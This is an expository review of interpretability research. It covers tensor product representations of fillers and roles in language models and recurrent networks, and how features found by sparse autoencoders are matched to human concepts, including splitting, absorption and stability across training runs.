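The sums differ, and we can recover the fillers from them using an unbinding vector for each role. A role's unbinding vector has a dot product of 1 with that role's vector and 0 with the other role's vector. The subject's unbinding vector is (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of the first sum are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), or "cats". The object's unbinding vector is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1), or "dogs". Exact unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

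A model's activation vector need not look like such a grid, so the version used in current experiments adds a linear map:

E = W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f₁ and r₁ are the first filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication that produces a grid, and W and b turn the summed grid into a list of the right length. For example, we can write the sum for "cats chase dogs" as (4, 3, 3, 1), take the sum and difference of the outer two numbers and then of the middle two, and add 1 to each result. This gives (6, 4, 7, 1), and the same steps give (7, 3, 5, −1) for "dogs chase cats". These numbers don't resemble the original fillers and roles, but another linear map can undo the change.

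If the formula holds, replacing "cats" with "dogs" as the subject adds the same vector, here (2, 2, −1, 1), whatever the object is. The two-unit code for Ann and Bill passes this test, but the version with two swapped entries fails. Fitting the formula can therefore reveal a lookup table that a probe with a hidden layer would miss.

### Replacing the model's vectors with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks have this structure without anyone building it in. Unlike a probe, their method, DISCOVER, constructs the entire vector from fillers and roles:

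1. Choose the fillers and a role scheme, and use them to describe each input.
2. Run the model on many inputs and record its activation vectors.
3. Train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's vectors come as close as possible to the model's.
4. For new inputs, put the formula's vector in place of the model's own and let the rest of the model run.

The score, approximation accuracy, is the share of inputs for which the whole output is still correct. It measures more than numerical closeness, since a formula could get most of a vector right but miss the part that later computation depends on.

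Their first example is a small recurrent network, a type that reads its input one element at a time. It compresses a list of up to six letters into a vector of 64 numbers, then writes the list backwards. All ten trained copies reversed new lists perfectly. McCoy and colleagues fitted five role schemes to each:

| Role scheme | Roles of Q, M, Z and C in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
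| Left-to-right | First, second, third, fourth | 6 | Poor |
| Right-to-left | Fourth-to-last, third-to-last, second-to-last, last | 6 | Nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | Both positions together | 21 | At least 99.98% in every copy |
| Neighbours | The letters before and after | 729 | Worse than bidirectional |
| Bag-of-words | The same role for all | 1 | Poor |

The bag-of-words scheme is the null hypothesis, under which the network records letters but not their order. It fails, which is unsurprising for a network that reverses lists. Comparing the other schemes is more informative. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles have the same number of adjustable parameters, yet only one fits well, and the scheme with by far the most roles doesn't fit best, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the fit. The neighbour scheme can't distinguish AABAAA from AAABAA, but such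 lists are rare.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four types of network on three tasks: copying, reversing, and interleaving letters from both ends, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% in one of the twelve combinations of network and task, and more than 99% in the rest. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant. The bag-of-words scheme fitted these networks reasonably well, so its earlier failure was due to what the other networks had learned rather than a general weakness of the scheme.

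### Sentences in seven language models

A language model has a vector for every token, so the experimenter has to choose a vector that might represent the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector for the full stop, the first token whose vector can draw on all the words. They examined five layers in each of Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B.

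They first trained a separate network to write out the preceding words from the full stop's vector alone. It got simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" right every time, in every model and at every layer. It typically reproduced over 85% of lists of three to five nouns and over 50% of more complex sentences word for word. When they gave this network the formula's vectors instead, with subject, verb and object as roles, it again got every simple sentence right. On the lists, the formula's vectors with bidirectional roles did about as well as the models' own vectors.

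For complex sentences, grammatical roles fitted clearly worse than positions counted from both ends, even after the researchers retrained the network to output a parse. The full stop's vector seems to record mainly word order, from which a later network can derive the grammar. Grammatical roles that fit badly at one token may still fit well at others, as they did in later experiments with GPT-OSS-20b.

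On complex sentences, the formula's vectors worked better than the model's own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a noisy version of the structure and the formula a clean one. This is plausible because the network learned from the model's vectors and must rely on something in them that the formula reproduces. But the formula also starts from the correct list of words and positions, so it can restore information that the model has lost. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how much of the sentence the model retains.

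### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

The network that read the full stops was not part of any language model, so those results don't show that the models use the structure themselves. McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with six tasks in four domains:

- Arithmetic: solve problems like 7 + −6 × 3.
- Logic: choose the first listed conclusion that follows from two premises about groups such as painters and gamblers.
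- Code: predict the result of a short Python program with two functions and two lists.
- Language: make a sentence passive, put it into the present tense, or turn it into a yes-or-no question.

The model got 76% of the logic problems right, 94% of the passive sentences and over 96% on each of the other tasks. The researchers then fitted a formula for each of its 25 layers and replaced the vectors of all input tokens that varied between examples, at every layer at once.

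The best scheme assumed that each token's vector contains the token itself and all earlier ones, in roles specific to the task. Under this scheme, the vector for "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" contains "spy" in the role of a subject noun relative to an object noun. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. Schemes that put only the token itself in each vector did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine several fillers.

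The evidence for task-specific roles is weaker. On the three language tasks, plain bidirectional positions came close to the best scheme while using fewer roles. The evidence from logic is stronger, because the task-specific scheme did best there with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). Some task-specific roles also contain a lot of context. In arithmetic, for example, a number's role includes its sign and the operators that have appeared so far. When roles contain more of the input, a good fit is weaker evidence that the model combines parts by a simple rule.

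### Moving a word to another role

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, we can replace one pair with another. To change the third letter of Q M Z to U, we subtract the formula's vector for "Z in third place" from the model's vector and add the formula's vector for "U in third place". Subtracting "polite" as a modifier of the object and adding it as a modifier of the subject should make the model respond as if the adjective had moved.

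McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS-20b, with 100 examples of each. On average, the output changed as predicted 90.3% of the time. Some examples:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer changes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to the other | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
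| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Moving a relative clause between a singular and a plural noun can also require a different verb form in the answer. Random damage to the vectors would be unlikely to produce that change.

These results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the constituents of such a sum are not actually present and so can't cause anything. The word "polite" has no separate place in the vector, and each edit changes every number in it. Yet adding and subtracting the pair that contains "polite" has the effect we would expect if the model's later computation responded to that constituent. Someone who requires constituents to be physically separate can still reject this conclusion, but would need another explanation for why the edits work.

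McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the edits merely moved words to a different place in line. Take these two changes:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

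In both, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but its grammatical role changes differently. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. Instead, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. With relative clauses, however, edits meant for the other sentence succeeded up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS-20b therefore uses grammatical roles, but it also seems to use word order in some constructions.

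In most of these edits, the researchers changed the vectors of many tokens because, under the scheme, later tokens contain traces of earlier ones. Editing only the word's own token worked almost as well for replacing a word but much less well for moving it. A word's identity therefore seems to be concentrated at its own token, while its place in the structure is spread over several tokens. An experimenter who edits a single token may wrongly conclude that a model has no representation of roles.

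### Combinations the formula has not seen

A good fit, even with successful edits, doesn't prove that the model reuses one representation of "cats" in different roles. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can give every filler-role pair its own unrelated vector, so it would also fit a model that stores "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separately.

To rule this out, the experimenter keeps certain pairs out of the formula's training data. For instance, C might never appear in third place, although it appears elsewhere and other letters appear in third place. The formula can then predict the vector for the missing pair if the model combines fillers and roles by a rule, but not if the model stores each pair separately.

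| Code in the model | Fit on familiar pairs | Fit on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vector for each sentence | Fails on new sentences | Fails |
| Separate vector for each pair | Succeeds | Fails |
| Fillers bound to roles by a rule | Succeeds | Succeeds |

McCoy and colleagues confirmed the last two rows with two networks whose encoding they had chosen. One network's input vectors were tensor products, and the other's were sums of random vectors, one for each pair. Both networks copied lists almost perfectly, and the formula fitted both on familiar pairs. On new pairs, it did well for the tensor products but failed completely for the random vectors.

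The pairs have to be new under every plausible role scheme. Suppose "doctor" never appears as a subject in the training data but does appear as the object of a preposition, in about the same place in the sentence. If the model partly uses word order, the formula could learn the missing pair from those examples. McCoy and colleagues therefore used sentences in which each grammatical role always has the same position.

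Chance is higher than it might seem. If an input has n new pairs, the formula can still place all the familiar words correctly, which leaves n words for n gaps. One of the n! possible arrangements is right, so guessing succeeds half the time with two new pairs and about 17% of the time with three. For GPT-OSS-20b, the accuracies with two new pairs were as follows:

| Task | Ordinary training | With a penalty on unneeded dimensions |
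|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Logic | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Passive | 100% | 100% |
| Present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

The penalty discourages the formula from giving each pair its own vector. The researchers used these examples to choose the penalty's strength, so the scores in the table may be slightly too high, but separate test pairs gave broadly similar results. With several new pairs, the formula clearly beat chance on every task except arithmetic. It also passed at full stops in the seven models, except at the first layer of some. For three of the seven models, the penalty raised accuracy on inputs with five new pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%, where chance is below 1%.

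The penalty can't have created this regularity by itself. It favors formulas with a shared "cats", but their predictions would be wrong if the model's vectors had no such shared part. A failure without the penalty, however, is weak evidence about the model. The arithmetic results are also hard to interpret, because there are only ten digits and the researchers kept three of them out of each position, which left few examples for learning the rule.

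This is the best evidence so far that a language model's vectors combine by rule. It is weaker than systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because the pairs were new only to the formula, and GPT-OSS-20b had presumably been trained on most such combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that networks may develop rule-like vectors only for combinations that appeared in their training, in which case a network would have reusable parts but could not combine them freely.

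### What the fit leaves open

DISCOVER needs a person to supply the roles. If no role scheme fits, the model may have no such structure, or the experimenter may not have tried the right scheme. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues preferred tasks for which people could guess the roles in advance.

A scheme can also be richer than the code it fits. If a network recorded only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because training could make the formula ignore the right-to-left position in each role. McCoy and colleagues used the same scheme for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS-20b, although the layers probably contain different information, so the scheme could be richer than the code in some of them. To find out which roles a model distinguishes, the experimenter would have to merge or remove roles until the fit gets worse.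 McCoy and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to know whether any such structure fits.

The method also does not show how a network produces its vectors. The vectors can fit the formula even if the network never computes tensor products. Several other proposed codes for structures are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit supports the whole family of codes.

For the same reason, the fit can't show whether a concept is local or distributed. The map W can place a filler in one unit or spread it over thousands. The fit also can't distinguish discrete concepts from graded ones, because the experimenter enters each filler as either present or absent. Tensor products can represent a blend, such as a role that is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", but McCoy and colleagues did not test for blends.

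Their tasks also favour finding symbols, because a short program could solve each one and all the words were single tokens in simple patterns. Much of language is less regular, and a model might handle the irregular parts quite differently.

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as support for Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems, partly because the edits worked only 90.3% of the time. The failed edits are weak evidence for this view, because edits can also fail if the formula is slightly wrong or the role scheme doesn't quite match the model's. The good fits are easier to reconcile with their view than with the idea that networks don't use symbols at all.

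### Probes with separate fillers and roles

Fillers and roles can also simplify probes. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, returned to the model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for its board need a direction for each of three states (empty, mine and yours) on each of 64 squares, or 192 directions in total. Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and the states as fillers. Their probe turns the activation vector into a grid B with a linear map and computes

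score(square, state) = r · (B f)

where r is the vector for the square and f the vector for the state. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, it reached the same 99% accuracy as the linear probes with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. An ordinary compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%.

One of their controls makes the accuracy less impressive. They replaced the model's vectors with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state, and the probe again scored 99%. This artificial code has no shared parts, so a high score can't show that the Othello model has them. With 64 numbers per square, the probe can reproduce the separate linear probes.

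The vectors the probe learned for the squares are better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the vectors, compared with 24% for the random code and 3% for boards filled at random. The model therefore seems to represent neighbouring squares in related ways. These results don't show whether it uses the same "mine" on every square. An experimenter could test that by leaving some combinations of square and state out of the probe's training.

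Lee and colleagues also edited the model's board, for example by changing a piece from "mine" to "yours". The predicted legal moves then matched the new board with almost no errors, but edits along the ordinary linear directions worked just as well. They therefore present the probe as a more compact description of directions researchers already knew, and do not claim that the model itself stores the board as a tensor product.

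### One structure behind several methods

Zhang and McCoy argue that fillers and roles explain why several methods for studying models work. They fitted the tensor product formula to vectors for lists of six numbers and for sentences like "the actor will see the chef", then derived other methods from the formula.

Analogies are the simplest case. If E(2, 1, 7) is the vector for the list 2, 1, 7, the formula predicts

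E(2, 1, 7) − E(3, 1, 0) + E(3, 5, 0) = E(2, 5, 7)

because the pairs for 3 in first place, 1 in second place and 0 in third place cancel. In networks that copy or reverse lists, the correct vector was the closest match for 99.2% of such analogies.

A linear probe for the subject becomes a form of unbinding that undoes the map W, applies the subject's unbinding vector and compares the result with each filler. Zhang and McCoy calculated such probes from the fitted formula without training them on labels. For the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the calculated probe identified 100% of subjects, and a probe trained on labels identified 99.8%. For ModernBERT, the calculated probe identified 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%.

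The calculated probes also tended to do badly where trained ones did. In one recurrent network that reverses lists, the calculated probe identified the first number only 57% of the time, and the trained probe 59%. Yet the network still produced the whole reversed list 99.96% of the time when the formula's vectors replaced its own. So the failure of a linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

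Zhang and McCoy applied the same approach to activation patching, which copies a vector from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. They took two prompts that differed only in the subject, such as "linguist" and "actor", and used the formula to calculate the difference between their vectors. In OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20b, the calculated edits had almost exactly the same effects as real copying across layers and tokens, with correlations above 0.999.

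This shows that one description can account for many observations, but most of the derivations don't depend on shared fillers. The numbers in the analogy would cancel just as well if "1 in second place" had a vector unrelated to "1 in first place". Even the calculated probes don't rule this out. The sentences contained 82 different words in three roles, and the formula had at least 128 numbers for each word and four for each role, enough to give every word-role pair its own vector.

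The new-pair test again gives the stronger evidence. Zhang and McCoy kept one number out of each position in the lists while fitting the formula. On lists that included at least one of these new pairs of number and position, the networks still produced the right output 94% of the time on average, though one network that copies lists fell to 82%. In the embedding models, the formula explained 95% of the variation among sentences with new pairs and 97% among sentences with familiar pairs. If subject, verb and object each accounted for a third of the variation, replacing one of them with an average would lower the figure to about 65%. The formula must therefore have predicted most of the new pairs' contribution correctly.

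A program that finds the concepts in a model might learn a dictionary that lists "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate items. An experimenter who matched these items to a flat list of nouns could count them as duplicates or miss one. Zhang and McCoy's result suggests that such items can have a common part, which is visible only when the reference set includes roles.

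## Matching automatically discovered features to the set

All the tests so far look for concepts that people named, so they can miss anything the reference set leaves out. An alternative is to run an algorithm on the activation vectors without labels, then compare the groups or directions it finds with the reference set. A match is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because a probe is trained on the labels.

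### Clusters of activation vectors

The simplest such algorithm is clustering, which sorts similar vectors into groups. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took about 210,000 words from news sentences, leaving out grammar words and frequent words. They computed BERT's vector for each word in its sentence. They repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the spread within groups, until 1,000 groups were left.

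A cluster counted as matching a human label if at least 90% of its words had that label. In BERT's last layer, 30% of clusters matched a part of speech, 23% a pattern of capital letters and only 3.9% a WordNet category. Yet when three annotators examined 279 of the clusters, they found 243 (87%) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages and another contained those used for sums of money, whereas the part-of-speech labels have only "cardinal number" for both. Other clusters separated land, sea and flying animals. A cluster can therefore fail to match just because the reference set lacks its concept.

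The 90% rule also favours broad labels. A cluster of German place names matches "proper noun", even though it contains only a tiny share of all proper nouns. This probably explains part of the gap between parts of speech and WordNet. Clustering is also limited because it puts each vector in exactly one group, so an owl can't be in both a cluster of birds and a cluster of nocturnal animals.

### Sparse autoencoders

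A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes this restriction. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = Act(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Each entry of a is the activation of one SAE feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. The SAE usually has many more features than the vector has units (for example, 65,000 features for 2,304 units), but typically only a few dozen or a few hundred features are active for any one token.

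Two versions of the SAE are common. A ReLU SAE replaces negative scores in z with zero and minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of all activations, weighted by λ. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K highest scores and minimises only the reconstruction error.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can represent this vector as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a total activation of 2.8, or as 2 times the third direction, with a total activation of 2. Both are exact, but the penalty is lower for the second, which has a single active feature.

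This design limits what a match can show. A concept with its own SAE feature may still be distributed, since the feature is a direction in the model's activations, which can span many units. The sparsity penalty or Top-K rule makes most feature activations zero, so an on-off pattern is weak evidence that the concept is discrete. A sum of features also doesn't show which role each concept plays, unless the role is part of the feature, as in "actor as subject".

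### Scoring features against concepts

A feature and a concept are easiest to compare as sets of tokens: those on which the feature is active, and those that have the concept's label. The usual score is

F1 = 2 × (tokens in both sets) / (tokens in the feature's set + tokens in the concept's set)

Testing only single features can underestimate how well the discovered features match a concept. Suppose 1,000 tokens refer to birds. One feature is active on 1,500 tokens for flying animals, including 900 of the bird tokens, and another is active on 2,000 tokens for vertebrates, including 950 of the bird tokens. Their F1 scores for "bird" are 0.72 and 0.63. If both are active on 950 tokens, 860 of which refer to birds, the combination scores 0.88.

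In the opposite case, the SAE may have separate features for owls, robins and penguins. No token activates all three, but the union of the three features may match "bird" well, so the experimenter has to try combining features with both "and" and "or". As when picking the best single unit, the experimenter must score the features on different tokens from those used to choose them. Running the same search for random lists of equal size shows how good a match can arise by chance.

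The matching should also run in both directions, so that a concept and a feature correspond only if each is the other's best match. The best feature for "owl", for example, may be a general bird feature whose best match is "bird".

### When a feature can match a concept

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three standards for a match. A feature or combination *detects* birds if it is active on every bird token, so a feature active on all tokens also detects birds. It *separates* birds if it is also inactive on every other token in the data. It *approximates* the concept if it also excludes regions of the activation space that contain no data. The third standard matters for unfamiliar inputs, because a feature that perfectly separates the birds in a dataset can still be active on many inputs the dataset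 doesn't contain.

For ReLU SAEs, they prove when separation is possible. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the answer depends on convex hulls. The convex hull of some points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band around nails. One feature can separate a concept if and only if

Conv(concept) ∩ Conv(everything else) = ∅

where Conv is the convex hull and, in the exact statement, the second hull includes its boundary. Several features together need less. They can separate the concept if its hull contains none of the other points, or points that others approach arbitrarily closely.

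For example, if "bird" is at (0, 0) and three other concepts are at (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), no single feature can separate "bird" from the others, because the triangle they form contains (0, 0). Three features can do so together if one is active where the first coordinate is below 1, another where the second coordinate is below 1, and another where the second coordinate is above −1. Only "bird" activates all three. But if birds are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and bats are at (0, 0), no such combination works, because any feature active on both groups of birds is also active halfway between them, where the bats are.

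In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, one ReLU feature scored an F1 of 0.41 for a concept surrounded by others, and seven together scored 0.89. Just three features from a Top-K SAE scored 0.96. Top-K features compete for the K places, so each can gain extra boundaries from the others.

The theorem gives a condition under which suitable features could exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The condition is also easy to meet when there is little data, for the same reason that a linear probe can fit random labels for 300 nouns.

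A combination of features can even match a concept that was absent from the SAE's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on image vectors with and without pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A single Top-K feature reached an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included tench, and the best combination still reached 0.80 when it didn't. A good score from several features is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

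### Mapping 1,628 concepts into Gemma

In their largest test with a fixed reference set, Zhang and colleagues used 36 public SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors after layer 12. Half were ReLU SAEs and half were Top-K SAEs. Each had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and one of six levels of sparsity. The inputs were 168,964 vocabulary tokens made up of English letters, each placed after two examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". Most of the 1,628 concepts concerned spelling, such as "starts with s", "starts with st" or "has a capital letter". The concepts also included 16 lists of English words, including weekdays and months, and broader groups such as "time".

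The study used formal concept analysis with tokens as objects and SAE features as attributes. In the strict form of this method, a feature covers a concept only if it is active on every one of the concept's tokens. This is too demanding for real data, since a single inactive token rules a feature out. In 96% of the nested pairs, such as "st" within "s", the larger concept had no node in the lattice.

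They therefore relaxed the rule and took as a concept's node the smallest feature active on at least 70% of its tokens. A concept had no node if there was no such feature, or if the smallest one was active on more than half of all tokens. The table gives the outcomes for nested pairs, in percent:

| Pair | Nodes nested as in the set | Same node for both | Neither node inside the other | Larger concept has no node |
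|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 58,104 pairs | 0.8 | 39 | 29 | 30 |
| Prefix in letter ("st" in "s") | 0.3 | 38 | 27 | 34 |
| Random part of a letter | 0.1 | 64 | 1.4 | 34 |
| Word list in group (weekdays in "time") | 12 | 21 | 60 | 7 |
| Random part of a group | 0.8 | 79 | 13 | 7 |

The random parts, which are arbitrary subsets of a letter's tokens, serve as a control. They usually get the same node as the letter, because the SAE has no features for them. Real prefixes are far more likely to get a node elsewhere. In one SAE, "tw" was assigned to the feature for "w" instead of the one for "t". Letter features tend to be active on tokens with the letter anywhere near the start, so "tw" belongs under both features, and the rule assigns it to the smaller one. The reference set is a tree in which each prefix has one parent, but the SAE's features overlap more like the lattice in which the owl was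 under both feathered animals and fliers.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an even stricter round-trip test. They went from each concept to its node, then from that node to the smallest human concept containing at least 70% of the node's tokens. They made about 58,600 attempts across 1,628 concepts and 36 SAEs. About 180 (0.3%) returned to the original concept, 57 of them for letters. Another 37.5% ended at a broader concept, and none ended at a narrower one.

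A linear probe on the same activation vectors predicted a token's first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so these failures don't mean that Gemma lacks the information. Yet the node matched the letter in only 5% of the combinations of letter and SAE. In the most common case, the node contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times too large. The node for "b", for instance, included "getBean" and "listBox".

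Working in the reverse direction, from features to concepts, gave better results in some cases. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of SAE features in which one was active on most of the other's tokens, and had Claude Haiku 5.5 describe both. When the broader feature was active on under 1% of tokens, 70% of 40 pairs passed a test for an is-a relation, such as Reuters under news media. But 87% of the features with a broader one above them were under a feature active on more than 10% of tokens, and only 3% of the tested pairs of that kind passed. The two directions aren't quite comparable, because a language model can describe almost any group of words, while a search for a matching feature is limited to those the SAE has.

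The experiment also tests spelling more than meaning, because its prompt is about first letters and includes no sentences to bring out the sense of a word. The word lists are in English, but some SAE features combined a word with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". A feature for weekdays in several languages would look too broad next to an English list. Applying the same mapping to WordNet nouns in sentences would test conceptual hierarchies better.

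### Splitting and absorption

Part of the mismatch comes from how SAEs economise on active features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain this with pets. Suppose a model represents a text about a dog as the sum of a "pet" direction and a "dog" direction, and a text about a cat as "pet" plus "cat". What the SAE learns depends on how many features it can spare for the topic:

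- With one, it learns a general pet feature that is active for both animals.
- With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature is active for all pets.
- With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

Feature splitting is the change from the first case to the second. The second case also has a lower sparsity penalty than the third. If "pet" is (1, 0, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1, 0), separate features need two activations of 1 to reconstruct (1, 1, 0), while a single feature with the combined direction needs one activation of 1.41.

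In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive on some of its examples because a more specific feature is active in its place. Zhang and colleagues describe a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 features and K = 40, in which the feature for "s" was inactive on 682 test tokens that start with "s". On 306 of them, including "stasis", a feature for the letter sequence "st" was active instead. Only 56% of the tokens that activate the "st" feature start with "s"; the others include "isStatic" and "RestController". The "st" feature therefore doesn't fit the usual description of absorption, in which a child concept replaces its parent. Across all the SAEs, 99.99% of the 7,067 absorbing features overlapped with the letter feature without either containing the other.

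When a feature has high precision but low recall, the experimenter should check which other features are active on the tokens it misses. If one or a few other features are regularly active in its place, the SAE has split the concept between them and the original feature. If no related feature is active, the SAE may not represent those examples as members of the concept.

The experimenter's choice of sparsity strongly affects the result. In the largest Top-K SAE, when a more specific feature was active, the letter feature was also active 41% of the time with K = 40, 91% with K = 160, and 99% with K = 640. But with K = 640, the letter feature was active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, so the 99% figure does not show a near-perfect hierarchy. The same activation vectors can thus seem to have a flat, hierarchical or muddled organisation depending on K, and a claim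 about hierarchy in SAE features means little without that value.

Hierarchies in image models have similar problems. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out what a good hierarchy of SAE features should do. For example, whenever "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too, usually at least as strongly, and the two should strengthen together. They found a reasonable basis for hierarchies in the features, but absorption regularly disrupted them. In a milder form of absorption, the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. If SAEs for language models do the same, the strength of a "bird" feature would be a poor measure of how typical a bird is, because a robin could score low just for having a strong "robin" feature.

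### Whether larger SAEs converge on the same features

Peng and colleagues argue that SAE features have fixed identities, even though features split as the dictionary grows. They assume that every vector is a sparse sum of directions, called atoms, from one fixed list. They then prove that larger dictionaries recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common, if the data meet certain conditions and an appropriate number of features is allowed to be active.

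To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from two embedding models, which produce one vector for each text. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components, a standard way to summarise data without sparsity, shared at most 15%.

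The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting should return, as in the case of the three pet features. A feature for words starting with "a" covered 96% of the "ab" words in the smallest SAE, 24% in one with 2,048 features, and 95% in the largest. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest. Too much sparsity may therefore be the main cause of splitting, which fits the results for letters in Gemma.

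If the atoms exist, they would be a natural reference set from the model itself. The evidence so far shows that common directions recur, which the theory predicts but other explanations also allow. Peng and colleagues leave activation vectors inside language models to future work. Their theory also doesn't fully determine the directions of nested concepts. For example, the direction for "dog" can include a negative amount of "pet" without changing when either feature is active. For such concepts, it is therefore safer to compare the tokens on which features are active than to compare directions.

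### Differences between training runs

Training an SAE twice from different random weights can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that different runs of an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Features varied more between runs for Top-K SAEs than for ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

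Later studies found more agreement, in smaller models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared three runs on Pythia-70M. With K = 64, 64% of the features in one run had a match in both others. The figure was 56% with K = 128 and 3% with K = 256. Pythia-70M has only 512 units per vector, so allowing 256 active features imposes little sparsity.

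Such percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. The studies by Gerasimov and Lim require a cosine of at least 0.7 between the two features' directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also describes a stricter criterion, which pairs features one to one and requires the weights that detect them to match as well. Chance doesn't explain the agreement under the looser criterion, since none of the features in one dictionary reached 0.7 when Lim and colleagues rotated it at random.

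Features that fail to reappear across runs matter less for most reference sets. In GPT-2, the descriptions of these unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, whereas stable features more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings. Deleting stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable features still occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't noise, but each run divided that subspace differently. The owl and penguin example had the same problem, since two pairs of directions described the same points equally well.

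An experimenter should therefore repeat the matching on several runs and report how many of them contain each match. If that takes too much compute, a method from Lim and colleagues can partly replace it. They used six statistics from a single run to predict how stable each feature would be across runs. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours. Contrary to their expectation, features with closer neighbours were more likely to recur.

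### Comparing with random features

A stable match is still unimpressive if random features would match as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which some part stays at or near its random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their features, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at recognising a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the best feature. They did as well as trained SAEs at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak (0.73 against 0.72).

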